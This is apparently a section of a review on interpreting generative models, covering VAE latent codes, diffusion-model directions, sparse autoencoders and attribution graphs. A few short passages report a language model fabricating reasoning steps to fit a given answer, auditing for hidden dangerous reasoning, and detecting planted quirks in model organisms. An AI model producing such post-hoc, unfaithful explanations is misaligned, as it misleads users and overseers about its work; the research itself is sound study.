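Two existing models would allow a better comparison. Hyun and colleagues trained the same medium-sized version of GAT on ImageNet and on FFHQ portraits, showing it about 25 million images in each case, counting repeats. Researchers could use Voynov and Babenko's method to learn the same number of directions in both models, then ask people to judge which directions are interpretable. Because only the ImageNet model uses category labels, they would also have to train a version on ImageNet without labels. Training further versions on 10 and 100 categories, with the same total number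 of photographs, would show whether the share of interpretable directions changes steadily as the number of categories increases.

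## The autoencoder inside general image and audio generators

The VAE inside many text-to-image systems has a different job from the VAEs described so far. It compresses pictures, while a second, much larger network generates the compressed versions. This arrangement, latent diffusion, has three parts:

1. An autoencoder learns to compress an image to a grid of numbers and to rebuild the image from it. Developers train it once and then freeze its weights.
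2. A diffusion model learns to produce such grids. It starts from a grid of random noise and removes the noise over many steps, guided by a text prompt.
3. The autoencoder's decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

### A grid of numbers instead of ten coordinates

An encoder that shrinks each side of an image by a factor of f and outputs C channels turns H × W pixels into H/f × W/f × C numbers. In Stable Diffusion, f is 8 and C is 4, so the 786,432 colour values in a 512 × 512 image become 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. FLUX, a later model, has 16 channels, and FLUX.2 has 32.

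Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, put the weight of the KL term in these VAEs at about 0.000001. Narrowing a coordinate's σ from 0.2 to 0.02 adds about 2.3 to the loss of an ordinary VAE, but only 0.0000023 at this weight. The encoder can therefore store almost any detail that helps the decoder. But with such a weak penalty, a random draw from the standard normal no longer decodes to a sensible picture, so a diffusion model has to produce the code.

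The code is laid out like a small picture. According to *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025), each position in FLUX's code corresponds to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. Varying one number mostly changes the area around one patch, out of 4,096 in a picture of this size. In a β-VAE with ten coordinates, a single number can move a heart to the right. In FLUX's code, moving the heart means changing every position that it leaves or enters, so no single number controls where the heart is or how large it is.

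### Colour in the codes of image autoencoders

Colour is the best-understood property of these codes. Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025), in *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, encoded 300 plain-coloured images and averaged each of the four channels over the image. PCA gave three main components, which explained 55%, 32% and 13% of the variance. The first followed brightness, and the other two together formed a colour wheel. Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Color Subspace*, did the same with 400 images and FLUX's VAE. Three components explained all the variance and arranged the images by hue, saturation and lightness.

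Three values (red, green and blue) fully describe a plain-coloured image, so three components are enough if the encoder responds to those values roughly linearly. This makes the result less surprising than it looks. The experiments do show that the encoder keeps colour in a simple arrangement, but plain images can't show how colour interacts with the other content of a real picture.

Arias and colleagues also encoded 80 grey patterns, switched off some of the channels and measured how much of the structure remained. On a scale where an empty code scores 0% and the full code 100%, channel 1 alone scored 72%. Channel 4, which carries the blue–orange axis, scored 56%, so it seems to represent both colour and shape. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because even reconstructions from the full code were poor, with a typical error of 27% of the brightness range. Channel 3 alone gave a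 lower squared error than all four channels together.

Santamaria and colleagues used photographs and added the same amount to one channel at every position, which is a more useful traversal for this kind of code. Small changes altered only the colour, and larger ones began to distort edges and textures. Most channels shifted the picture towards a mixture of colours, and different channels could have similar effects. Each channel matched a single colour dimension only in autoencoders with three channels, where one controlled brightness and the other two controlled the red–green and blue–yellow axes.

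Santamaria and colleagues also found these axes in five pretrained VAEs, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2, after combining the channels. A plain autoencoder with three channels lined up with the axes too. It has no diagonal posterior, so the mechanism that Rolínek and colleagues found in VAEs can't explain this. Santamaria and colleagues point to the statistics of natural images, in which one brightness axis and two axes of opposing colours vary independently.

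The colour directions also work as controls. To draw a car in the exact colour #7B3F00, Santamaria and colleagues' ColorTuning method first changes the prompt to "a brown car". Partway through generation, it estimates the finished picture, measures the car's colour and shifts the code along the colour directions to correct it. On the harder of two colour sets, FLUX produced the requested colour 5.9% of the time alone and 81.2% of the time with ColorTuning. Part of the gain probably comes from the colour name in the prompt, because generators follow names much better than numerical colour codes. Large corrections also distorted the object.

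These codes are hard to read with an ordinary traversal mainly because of the autoencoder's design and purpose, rather than its broad training data. The convolutional design produces a grid of local values, and the KL weight is tiny because the code is meant for compression. The same autoencoder trained only on faces would still have this grid, and presumably no single number for age.

### Pitch, loudness and timbre in audio codes

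Audio generators compress sound in much the same way. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) studied three audio autoencoders: the VAE used by the music generators Stable Audio Open and DiffRhythm, and two with discrete codes, EnCodec and WavTokenizer. The study used about 31 hours of music, mostly Bach chorales, pop singing and drums.

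They first trained sparse autoencoders on the codes, with dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features, and then trained a linear classifier to predict pitch, loudness or timbre from the features. Each feature adds its activation times a learned weight to the score for a class, so one can see which features count towards which class. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.8 for the note C5 adds 1.6 to the score for C5.

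| Property | Classes | Accuracy | Chance, if classes are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 66 | 75–87% | 1.5% |
| Loudness, EnCodec | 20 | 56–63% | 5% |
| Loudness, the other two | 20 | 17–49% | 5% |
| Timbre | 20 | 17–46% | 5% |

Pitch is easy to read from the features. The lower scores for loudness and timbre are harder to judge, because a guess in the neighbouring class counts as wrong. Timbre here means only the spectral centroid, a measure of a sound's brightness. Paek and colleagues don't report how well the same classifier does on the raw codes, so the results show that the codes contain pitch in a simple form, but not that the sparse autoencoder was needed to find it.

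To test for causation, they added a multiple of a class's weights to the features and decoded the result. For one example chord from a chorale, this moved the sound towards C5, made it quieter or made it brighter, and largely preserved its other properties. They did not measure side effects over many recordings.

Paek and colleagues also followed DiffRhythm as it generated music from 500 prompts in 32 steps. For each property, they measured how far the classifier's output had moved from its starting value towards its final one:

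progress = average over classes of |pₜ − p₀| / |p_final − p₀|

If the probability of C4 starts at 0.02, ends at 0.10 and is now 0.08, its progress is 0.75. Pitch settled first, around step 21, followed by timbre and then loudness. Paek and colleagues describe loudness as unresolved at the last step, but every property's progress is 1 there by this formula, so the result can only mean that loudness kept changing until late.

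The order may also be due more to the classifiers than to DiffRhythm. Paek and colleagues trained them on codes of finished recordings, but the codes partway through generation still contain noise. A property might seem to settle late because its classifier is less accurate on noisy codes. Using the model's own estimate of the clean, finished code at each step could test this. In DiffRhythm's family of models, the current code is a mixture, (1 − σ) · clean code + σ · noise, and the network predicts v, the noise minus the clean code. Subtracting σ · v from the current code therefore gives an estimate of the clean code. Santamaria and colleagues use this estimate to measure colour during generation.

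For images, researchers have mostly applied sparse autoencoders to the diffusion network's activations instead of the VAE's code. *CASL* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder, links its features to human concepts with a linear mapping, and tests them by intervention, which are almost the same three stages as in the audio study. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) studies how activations change over the diffusion steps. It warns that a sparse autoencoder's training rewards only reconstruction, and that this determines which features end up in its dictionary.

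### Why directions are harder to find in a diffusion model

A GAN turns a latent code into a picture in one pass, so a direction is applied at one point. A diffusion model may run its network 50 times, feeding each result into the next step. A vector added to the starting noise passes through all these steps, and the same vector added later can have a different effect. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that the coarse structure of an image appears in the first steps, so a late change may not alter the layout.

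The prompt is a second input, so the same starting noise can produce a cat or a truck, and a direction in the noise that lengthens the cat's fur has no obvious counterpart in the truck. The coordinates of the starting noise, like those of StyleGAN's z, are no more meaningful than random directions, and a standard diffusion model has no mapping network to turn them into a more convenient code.

Turan, Siozopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators*, try to remove the problem of many steps. They train an encoder g that represents the state of the generator in new coordinates, in which one fixed matrix L describes the whole path from noise to image:

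g(image) ≈ e^L · g(noise)

In these coordinates, generation only stretches or shrinks the eigenvectors of L, so one can follow each of them from start to finish. They recovered editing directions this way. But they also proved that requiring linear motion doesn't determine the coordinates uniquely, because any invertible linear mixture of them also meets the requirement. Locatello and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in VAEs. Here, having to decode the coordinates back into images helps resolve it.

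Most other work studies the network's inner activations, usually in h-space, the middle layer of a U-Net. A U-Net is a network that first shrinks its activation maps and then enlarges them again.

### SCALEX: directions named by a prompt

Researchers studying GANs often find a direction first and name it afterwards, whereas Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, start from the name. They give Stable Diffusion a prompt such as "a doctor" and record the activations in h-space. They use a version of the model adapted to predict the finished picture in one step, which avoids getting a different result for each step.

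They then compare the neutral prompt with "a female doctor" and "a male doctor":

difference = distance(female, neutral) − distance(male, neutral)

The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. A positive difference means that the neutral prompt is closer to the male one. To check this against the model's output, Zeng and colleagues generated pictures from the neutral prompts and had CLIP, a network that matches images with text, classify the people in them. These are five of the ten professions:

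| Profession | Women, SD 1.5 | Difference, SD 1.5 | Women, SDXL | Difference, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 58% | −0.0003 | 60% | 0.0107 |
| Doctor | 45% | 0.0170 | 23% | 0.0371 |
| Chef | 12% | 0.0138 | 3% | 0.0185 |
| Police officer | 10% | 0.0295 | 7% | 0.0616 |
| Pilot | 2% | 0.0470 | 0% | 0.0917 |

Across all ten professions, the correlation between the two measures is −0.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.69 for the larger SDXL. Chefs are a clear exception, because SDXL drew far fewer women as chefs than as doctors even though the difference in h-space is smaller for chefs.

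The method is quick enough to apply to thousands of prompts, so it can also reveal associations that nobody thought to test. Zeng and colleagues grouped the activations for the captions of 24,700 food pictures. Most groups corresponded to kinds of food, such as soups or sandwiches, but one contained dishes that had only a square plate in common, and another contained dishes on rectangular plates.

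These patterns may come from the separate text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, rather than from the diffusion network. The encoder may already place "doctor" nearer to "male doctor". Zeng and colleagues intervened by adding the vector for "woman" minus the one for "man" while generating a king, a farmer and a scientist. The pictures changed as expected, but the paper shows only examples. The method also depends on the U-Net's middle layer, which newer transformer-based generators such as FLUX lack.

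### Borrowed and trained controls

GeoNaviDiff, Sun and colleagues' method for applying StyleGAN's controls to a diffusion model, suggests that one fixed vector is not enough for accurate editing. Its trained network takes the desired StyleSpace change, the current step and the photograph's activations, and returns a change suited to all three. The same smile control therefore produces a different vector for each photograph and step.

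The length of the activation vector matters too. Adding a step of length 0.5 at right angles to a vector of length 1 produces a vector of length about 1.12. In a U-Net, this increase upsets the balance with activations that bypass the middle layer and can cause visible flaws. GeoNaviDiff rotates the vector instead to keep its length the same.

The table compares it with e4e, which edits photographs through StyleGAN inversion, and Asyrp, which trains a separate h-space change for each attribute. Lower FID and higher DCI are better.

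| Method | Faces, FID | Animals, FID | Cars, FID | Faces, DCI | Animals, DCI | Cars, DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e4e | 75.7 | 26.7 | 84.1 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Asyrp | 53.9 | 20.9 | 28.5 | – | – | – |
| GeoNaviDiff | 26.8 | 13.7 | 18.9 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The improvement in FID shows the advantage of using a diffusion model to generate the edited image. The DCI scores are probably due largely to StyleSpace, which scored 0.75 on faces in Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman's own test. GeoNaviDiff therefore shows that fine edits can be made in h-space, but not that h-space already contains a coordinate for each property.

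All three datasets are narrow, yet Sun and colleagues still had to bring in controls from outside. This is some evidence that the obstacle is how diffusion models generate images, and would remain even if the training data contained only faces.

Another option for general models is to train the controls. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) used a method called SliderSpace to make sliders for FLUX. SliderSpace runs PCA on the CLIP embeddings of generated images, then trains a small change to FLUX's weights for each component. Cherep et al. trained 64 sliders for each of four domains, such as faces, and picked 10 per domain that were recognisable and useful. These sliders are convenient, but they explain less about FLUX than a GANSpace direction does about StyleGAN, because the axes come from CLIP and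 each slider changes the model's weights.

### Local geometry: how a generator responds to small changes

One can also study how strongly the output responds to small changes in a code, without naming the changes. Humayun, Amara and colleagues (2025), in *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold*, treat the generator near a code z as approximately linear, G(z) ≈ Az + b. The singular values σᵢ of the matrix A say how much it stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions. They define three measures:

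- **Local scaling**, Σ log σᵢ, is the logarithm of how much the generator expands a small volume around the code.
- **Local rank** is exp(−Σ αᵢ log αᵢ), where αᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values. It is roughly the number of directions in which the output can vary.
- **Local complexity** counts the linear pieces of the generator close to the code, so it is higher where the generator is less smooth.

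A generator that stretches one direction by a factor of 2 and shrinks another by half has a scaling of 0 and a rank of 1.65. If it stretches both by a factor of 2, the scaling is 1.39 and the rank is 2.

Humayun and colleagues measured these quantities in small diffusion models and in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where they approximated A with a projection to 120 dimensions. Among pictures generated from ImageNet prompts, diversity first rose and then fell as local scaling increased. They also trained a network on the scaling of 800,000 codes and used it to steer generation. Pictures steered toward higher scaling showed more of the background, while those steered toward lower scaling focused more on the subject. Local scaling can therefore be used as a control, although nobody chose its effect in advance.

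Local geometry can also help detect memorised training images. If a model has memorised an image, its output there may have no directions in which to vary. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) found that estimates of the number of such directions, called the local dimension, strongly predicted memorisation in cases ranging from two-dimensional toy data to Stable Diffusion. A low estimate can flag a likely copy, but identifying the original still requires data attribution.

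Humayun and colleagues mention large, varied training sets as one reason a model's behaviour can be hard to interpret, but they did not compare the geometry of models trained on narrow and broad datasets. Earlier, *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found surprisingly little curvature in VAEs trained on narrow datasets of celebrity faces and house numbers, which may explain why straight traversals of such models' latent spaces look natural.

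In latent diffusion models, by contrast, a tiny step can abruptly change what a picture shows. *Geometric Decoupling* (Liang, Chen and Lai, 2026) compares gradual moves from one grid of starting noise to another under ordinary prompts and under prompts that led to unnatural pictures. With the second kind of prompt, the finished codes followed a more roundabout path, with larger sudden jumps. Because the model and the starting noise were the same, the difference must come from the prompts. If unnatural pictures result mainly from prompts that the training data cover poorly, broader data should make the jumps rarer.

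## Large general models: does broad training data make behaviour harder to explain?

Schneider argues that AI becomes harder to understand as models grow and take in more training data. Schneider names the diversity of that data as one cause, along with network size and the combination of several training procedures. *Explainable Generative AI* similarly argues that reliance on large datasets makes it harder to trace and justify a single output. Both works are reviews, and neither tests the claim.

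Broad training data could make a model's behaviour harder to explain for several reasons. The model may represent more concepts than anyone can list, and each of its units may carry several meanings. Any output has more possible sources in the training data, which outsiders often can't inspect. People also use general models in ways nobody foresaw. Large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in nearly every kind of text, are a good case for checking these reasons one at a time.

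### More concepts than anyone can list

A dictionary of 336 object classes was enough to find many of the units in a GAN that draws kitchens or churches. A language model also has to represent grammar, chemistry, programming errors and the plots of novels, so researchers let a sparse autoencoder learn the list instead. For the activations x of one layer at one word, the autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)
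x̂ = Vz + c

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The list z is usually much longer than x, but the penalty λ keeps nearly all of z's entries at zero. Each entry is a feature, and a person or another language model labels it based on the texts that activate it. One feature from a commercial language model, for example, activates on text about the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish.

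Even very large dictionaries leave something out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, collect the published figures. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic, dictionaries of three sizes each explained at least 65% of the variance in one layer's activations. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share to the number of features n:

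unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 · n^−0.317

By this formula, 16,000 features leave 31% of the variance unexplained and a million leave 22%. Adding more features never brings the share below 18.6%, though this limit extrapolates beyond the sizes that Engels and colleagues measured.

The constant in the formula suggests that the number of concepts is not the only problem, since a long enough dictionary should solve that. Nobody has established what else is wrong. Some concepts may not fit the format of a sparse autoencoder, which represents each feature as a single direction. Language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, much as rotation took up two latent coordinates in the β-VAE trained on dSprites.

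### Superposition: several meanings in one unit

A layer with 500 units can have only 500 perpendicular directions. If the model represents more than 500 features, some of their directions have to overlap. Shi and colleagues call this overlap superposition if the features can still be read back accurately.

Three features in two units are enough to see how it works. Suppose the features are "French", "dog" and "computer code", with directions 120 degrees apart:

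French = (1, 0)
dog = (−0.5, 0.87)
code = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit responds to all three features, so no single label describes it. But if only "French" is active, the two units have the values (1, 0). Multiplying these by the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If "French" and "dog" are both active, each is recovered at half strength. If all three features are active, they add up to (0, 0), the same as when none are active.

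Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active together. If each of the three is independently active 30% of the time, two or more are active together in about 22% of cases. If each is active 1% of the time, this falls to about 0.03%. Broad data plausibly encourages superposition, because it contains more concepts and each of them is rarer. This gives some support to the claim that broad training data makes single units harder to interpret.

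The width of the network works in the opposite direction. For directions of length 1, the squared overlaps between one feature and all the others must average at least

(number of features ÷ number of units) − 1

With 1,000 features in 500 units, the minimum is 1. Doubling the number of features raises it to 3, and doubling the units as well brings it back to 1. Schneider treats larger models and more diverse data as causes of the same difficulty, but a wider model helps reduce superposition.

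A unit can have several meanings without superposition. As in the rotated codes that Locatello and colleagues described for VAEs, two units can each respond to the same two features even when the features' directions are orthogonal. This can happen even with very narrow training data.

Broad training data also makes it easier to mislabel what a coordinate represents. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators read the sentences that most activated a coordinate in BERT, an older language model. One coordinate got three confident but incompatible descriptions from three collections of text. This mistake is harder to make with a face generator, which produces only one kind of content. But annotators also found patterns for 82% of random directions, compared with 80% for the model's own coordinates and 14% for random sets of sentences, so a persuasive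 description is weak evidence that a coordinate means anything.

### Attribution graphs: following one answer through the model

A list of features doesn't show how a model reaches an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, with a method that works on one prompt at a time:

1. Train a substitute for part of the network. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the network's layers of ordinary neurons will output. The substitute for Haiku had 30 million features.
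2. Run it on the prompt. Add "error nodes" to make up the difference between its activations and the original model's, and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature and to the output. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 on a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 0.6.
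4. Remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand. The result is an attribution graph.
5. Intervene on the same features in the original model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

When Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph linked "Dallas" to "Texas", and then "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. The graph also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that operated alongside the two-step route.

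Less expectedly, when the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model end that line in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in about half of the poems they studied.

These interventions worked on a model with very broad training data, but Lindsey and colleagues chose the cases because the method had succeeded on them. They judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs covered only a small part of what the model did.

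Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, measured the method more systematically on a smaller model with 18 layers. The available figures describe different things:

| What the researchers measured | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation variance explained, one layer | Claude 3 Sonnet | at least 65% |
| Next words that the substitute model got the same as the original | 18-layer model | 50% |
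| Influence on the output through paths without error nodes | 18-layer model | 61% |
| Prompts with a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 25% |

Subtracting any of these figures from 100% does not give the share of behaviour that is still unexplained. The 50%, for example, covers only words that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy ones. The 25% is an opinion about whole prompts.

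Only some of the causes of these failures plausibly involve breadth. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the error nodes partly to dictionaries too small to have a feature for every concept the model might represent, as the breadth claim would predict. In one case, someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

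Attention is a different problem. Haiku was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, and it answered (B). The graph showed that a feature on the correct option led to the answer "B", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining. The same problem would presumably arise in a model trained only on multiple-choice history questions.

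*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weights into components and traces influence between them. Another reason for caution is that an attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another on a given input, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone.

The strengths can also be wrong. Suppose attention scores two words at 10 and 0, which gives the first word a weight of 0.99995. The slope is almost flat there, so the gradient predicts that lowering the first score to 0 would reduce the weight by about 0.0005. The two scores would actually then be equal, and the weight would drop to 0.5.

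### A small part of the activations with a large effect

Unexplained variance may be less serious than it looks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, starts from the words a model could produce rather than from a learned dictionary. For each layer and each word (or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary, the researchers computed how a small change in the activations would affect the chance of producing that word now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives one direction per word at each layer. They define the J-space as the part of the activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions.

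Shi and colleagues report that, for a set of concepts, the J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. In the main intervention, replacing this part with another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when everything else was replaced instead. A dictionary that explains 65% of the variance could therefore contain or miss most of what matters for a task.

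When its J-space was suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. However, the method finds directions only for concepts that correspond to a single vocabulary entry. Shi and colleagues found no replication of the results, some of which come from models that outsiders can't inspect.

### Are the features real, and are they useful?

Attribution graphs and dictionaries explain a model only if their features correspond to something the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while explaining about 71% of the variance.

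On real language models, they compared trained dictionaries with versions in which they fixed or restricted some of the parameters to random values. The restricted versions scored almost as well:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Can a description predict when the feature is active? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Can one feature detect a given concept? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Does editing features change the intended fact? | 0.73 | 0.72 |

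These versions were only partly random, because the rest of the autoencoder still learned from the model's activations. Shi and colleagues also cite a test by Makelov and colleagues on a task where researchers already knew much of the mechanism. In that test, a dictionary with fixed random directions was markedly worse than a trained one at controlling the model's answer. The criticism therefore applies most clearly to the usual scores.

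The scores also have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 dictionaries trained on artificial data with a perfect one, built from 4,096 true features and their exact activations. Shi and colleagues report that the perfect dictionary ranked below 11 of the trained ones on one standard score.

It is also unclear what counts as one feature, because a dictionary can split a concept into many narrow features or leave a feature inactive where it should be active. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for words beginning with S did not respond to "short" because a separate feature for that word was active instead. Someone who read only the first feature's strongest examples would miss this.

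Feature splitting can occur even in simple data. Makelov and colleagues made artificial data with just two clusters, and a dictionary of 1,000 features still achieved a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. Since the method can produce spurious features from such simple data, its errors on a language model are poor evidence that broad training data is the cause.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used a statistical test that limits false discoveries and found that 129 of 512 very active features in a small language model carried information about whether a film review was positive. Enkhbayar goes too far in describing the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, because a feature for French text, for example, could be real but unrelated to whether a reviewer liked the film.

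Other critics accept that features may be meaningful but doubt they are useful. In 113 classification tasks, a classifier that used a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than one that used the model's activations directly. Simple prompting also beat sparse autoencoders at making a model talk about a chosen subject. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

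Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the researcher names the concept in advance in all these tests. An autoencoder's reconstruction can only lose information, so it would be surprising if it beat the original activations at detecting a known concept. The autoencoder's advantage is that it produces candidate concepts nobody had thought of, such as those that predict which headlines people click, or the planned rhymes in Haiku's poems.

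The reply is convincing for headlines, where a concept that predicts clicks is useful whether or not the language model relies on it. But explaining a model requires knowing that the model uses the concept, and an intervention is still the only good way to find out. For a general model, it makes sense to use a dictionary to find concepts that no person would have listed, and then use interventions to test the few that matter for the behaviour in question.

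### More sources, unforeseen uses and closed models

Broad training data also means there are more places to search for the source of an output. A sentence about aspirin could draw on textbooks, forums, news reports and novels, whereas a face from a portrait GAN can only come from portraits. Schneider adds that a finished system may combine public data, purchased data, a company's own documents and users' uploads, so it can even be unclear whose data to search. However, in Kong and Chaudhuri's simple cluster model, more variety in the same number of examples would make attribution easier.

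The problem of unforeseen uses seems more serious. A plain GAN receives random codes from a known distribution, so anyone can sample 10,000 of them and see what the model usually does. But users write a language model's inputs, and 50 languages, 1,000 tasks and 1,000 subjects already give 50 million combinations. No test set covers them all, and Schneider concludes that people need to understand such models as a whole instead of relying on tests. The scrambled malware request is a problem for this conclusion, because the explanation failed on the kind of unusual input that a test set would also have missed.

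Lindsey and colleagues say that if they used their method to look for dangerous reasoning in a model and found none, they would regard this as only modest evidence that the model was safe, because there would be a significant chance that the method had missed it.

Part of this difficulty arises because the models accept free text, not because their training data is broad. A model trained only on recipes would also accept any prompt, but people would have less reason to ask it about medicine or malware, and its answers outside cooking would probably matter less.

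Secrecy is the easiest of these mechanisms to separate from breadth. Schneider notes that researchers outside companies such as OpenAI and Google can't see the internals or training data of their most widely used models, which rules out many explanation methods. Anthropic's staff could trace Haiku's answers because they had its weights. But some general models are open. Google released the weights of Gemma 2 together with more than 400 sparse autoencoders for it, and the developers of OLMo 2 published its whole training pipeline and data. Narrow models can also be secret. A hospital, for example, could keep a GAN trained only on chest scans to itself. Explaining an open model can still take a lot of computation. Training the autoencoders for Gemma 2 took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

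### The opposing case: variety may produce interpretable features

Some researchers expect the reverse of Schneider's claim. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton and colleagues, 2020) proposes the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features arise only if the training data are diverse enough. The reasoning is that a network can memorise accidental details if its training data vary little, but with more varied data it has to rely on general properties, which people tend to have names for.

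Hilton and colleagues studied a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could vary the number of levels without changing the game. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, judged how interpretable each agent's features were, and tested the agents on unseen levels. With only 100 training levels, the features often responded to irrelevant background objects. With more, the features were generally easier to interpret and the agents did better on unseen levels.

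This experiment comes close to testing the effect of breadth, because the game and the task stayed the same. But people scored the features by eye, and interpretability was only shown to correlate with generalisation across a few agents. All the levels also came from one game. The finding fits what Jahanian and colleagues saw in BigGAN, where directions could change images further in categories with more varied photographs. Neither result shows what happens when a network learns a thousand unrelated games.

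Language models offer some support on a larger scale. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Haiku that work the same way in several languages, and these were more common in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. Features used for addition in arithmetic problems were also active in quite different contexts that required adding. Understanding one shared mechanism helps explain behaviour in many contexts, so explanation need not get harder in proportion to the number of subjects a model covers. However, the two models differed in size and ability, so breadth of training data may not be the reason for the difference between them.

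The evidence on scale in image classifiers is less encouraging. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that activated a unit strongly or weakly and asked which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine models, neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret, and none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014. A 2024 follow-up used an automatic score instead of human judges to assess units in 835 vision models, and found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units.

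These studies suggest that scale alone does not solve the problem. They are weaker evidence about breadth, because a larger training set may contain more photographs of the same things, and the models also differed in architecture and training method. The studies also test single units, which superposition would affect most. A model could still have directions that are easy to interpret even if its units are not.

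### Asking the model

Users can ask a language model to explain its output, such as why it recommended a medicine, and get a fluent answer in seconds. This is impossible with a GAN. Schneider warns that the explanation comes from the same model, so it can contain invented facts and faulty reasoning like any other output.

Lindsey and colleagues found a case of this. Given a target answer to a calculation, Haiku wrote out steps that appeared to lead to it. The attribution graph showed that the model had instead worked backwards from the target and made up an intermediate value to fit.

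The J-space results suggest that a model can report on only a small set of its internal representations, and that most of its processing happens outside them. Even an honest answer from the model could therefore be incomplete, much as a person can explain a choice of words but not how they recognised a face.

Another option is to train a second model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about the first model's activations. This method doesn't rely on the first model's own descriptions of itself. How well the oracle works depends heavily on how the first model was trained.

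### What else changes along with breadth

A portrait GAN and a commercial language model differ in much more than the range of their training data:

- The language model has far more parameters, and its training set is far larger as well as more varied.
- It uses a transformer, which produces text one token at a time, while most GANs use convolutions and produce a whole image at once.
- Its training has several stages, usually from predicting text to following instructions to matching people's preferences.
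- It responds to a prompt and may also use search engines or other programs.
- Outsiders often have no access to its weights or data.

Any of these could be why Haiku is harder to explain than a GAN that generates images of churches. Schneider's survey groups most of them as one source of complexity. None of the language-model studies above trained the same architecture from scratch on equal amounts of narrow and broad text and then compared how well people could explain the resulting models.

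The closest experiments involve fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) taught small language models a harmless quirk, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines. They tested whether activation oracles and three other methods could detect the quirk from the models' activations. Some models were trained only on examples of the quirk, and others on equal parts quirk examples and unrelated text. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, since a stronger quirk would be easier to detect.

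Minder and colleagues had earlier found that adding unrelated training data made quirks harder to detect. A likely reason is that a model trained only on data about cakes can shift all its activations in a cake-related direction without increasing its training loss, while in a mixture the same shift increases the loss on every other subject. That would support the claim that broad training data makes behaviour harder to explain, at least for behaviour learned late in training.

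Across the 61 models that Szablewski and colleagues trained, though, few differences between training methods were consistent across quirks, detection methods and architectures. The main exception was mixing the quirk into the model's original preference training, alongside its ordinary data. Quirks trained this way were often harder to find, but the timing and form of the training had also changed, so the breadth of the data was still not the only difference. Quirks that a model learned by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder to detect, even though the quirk was the same.
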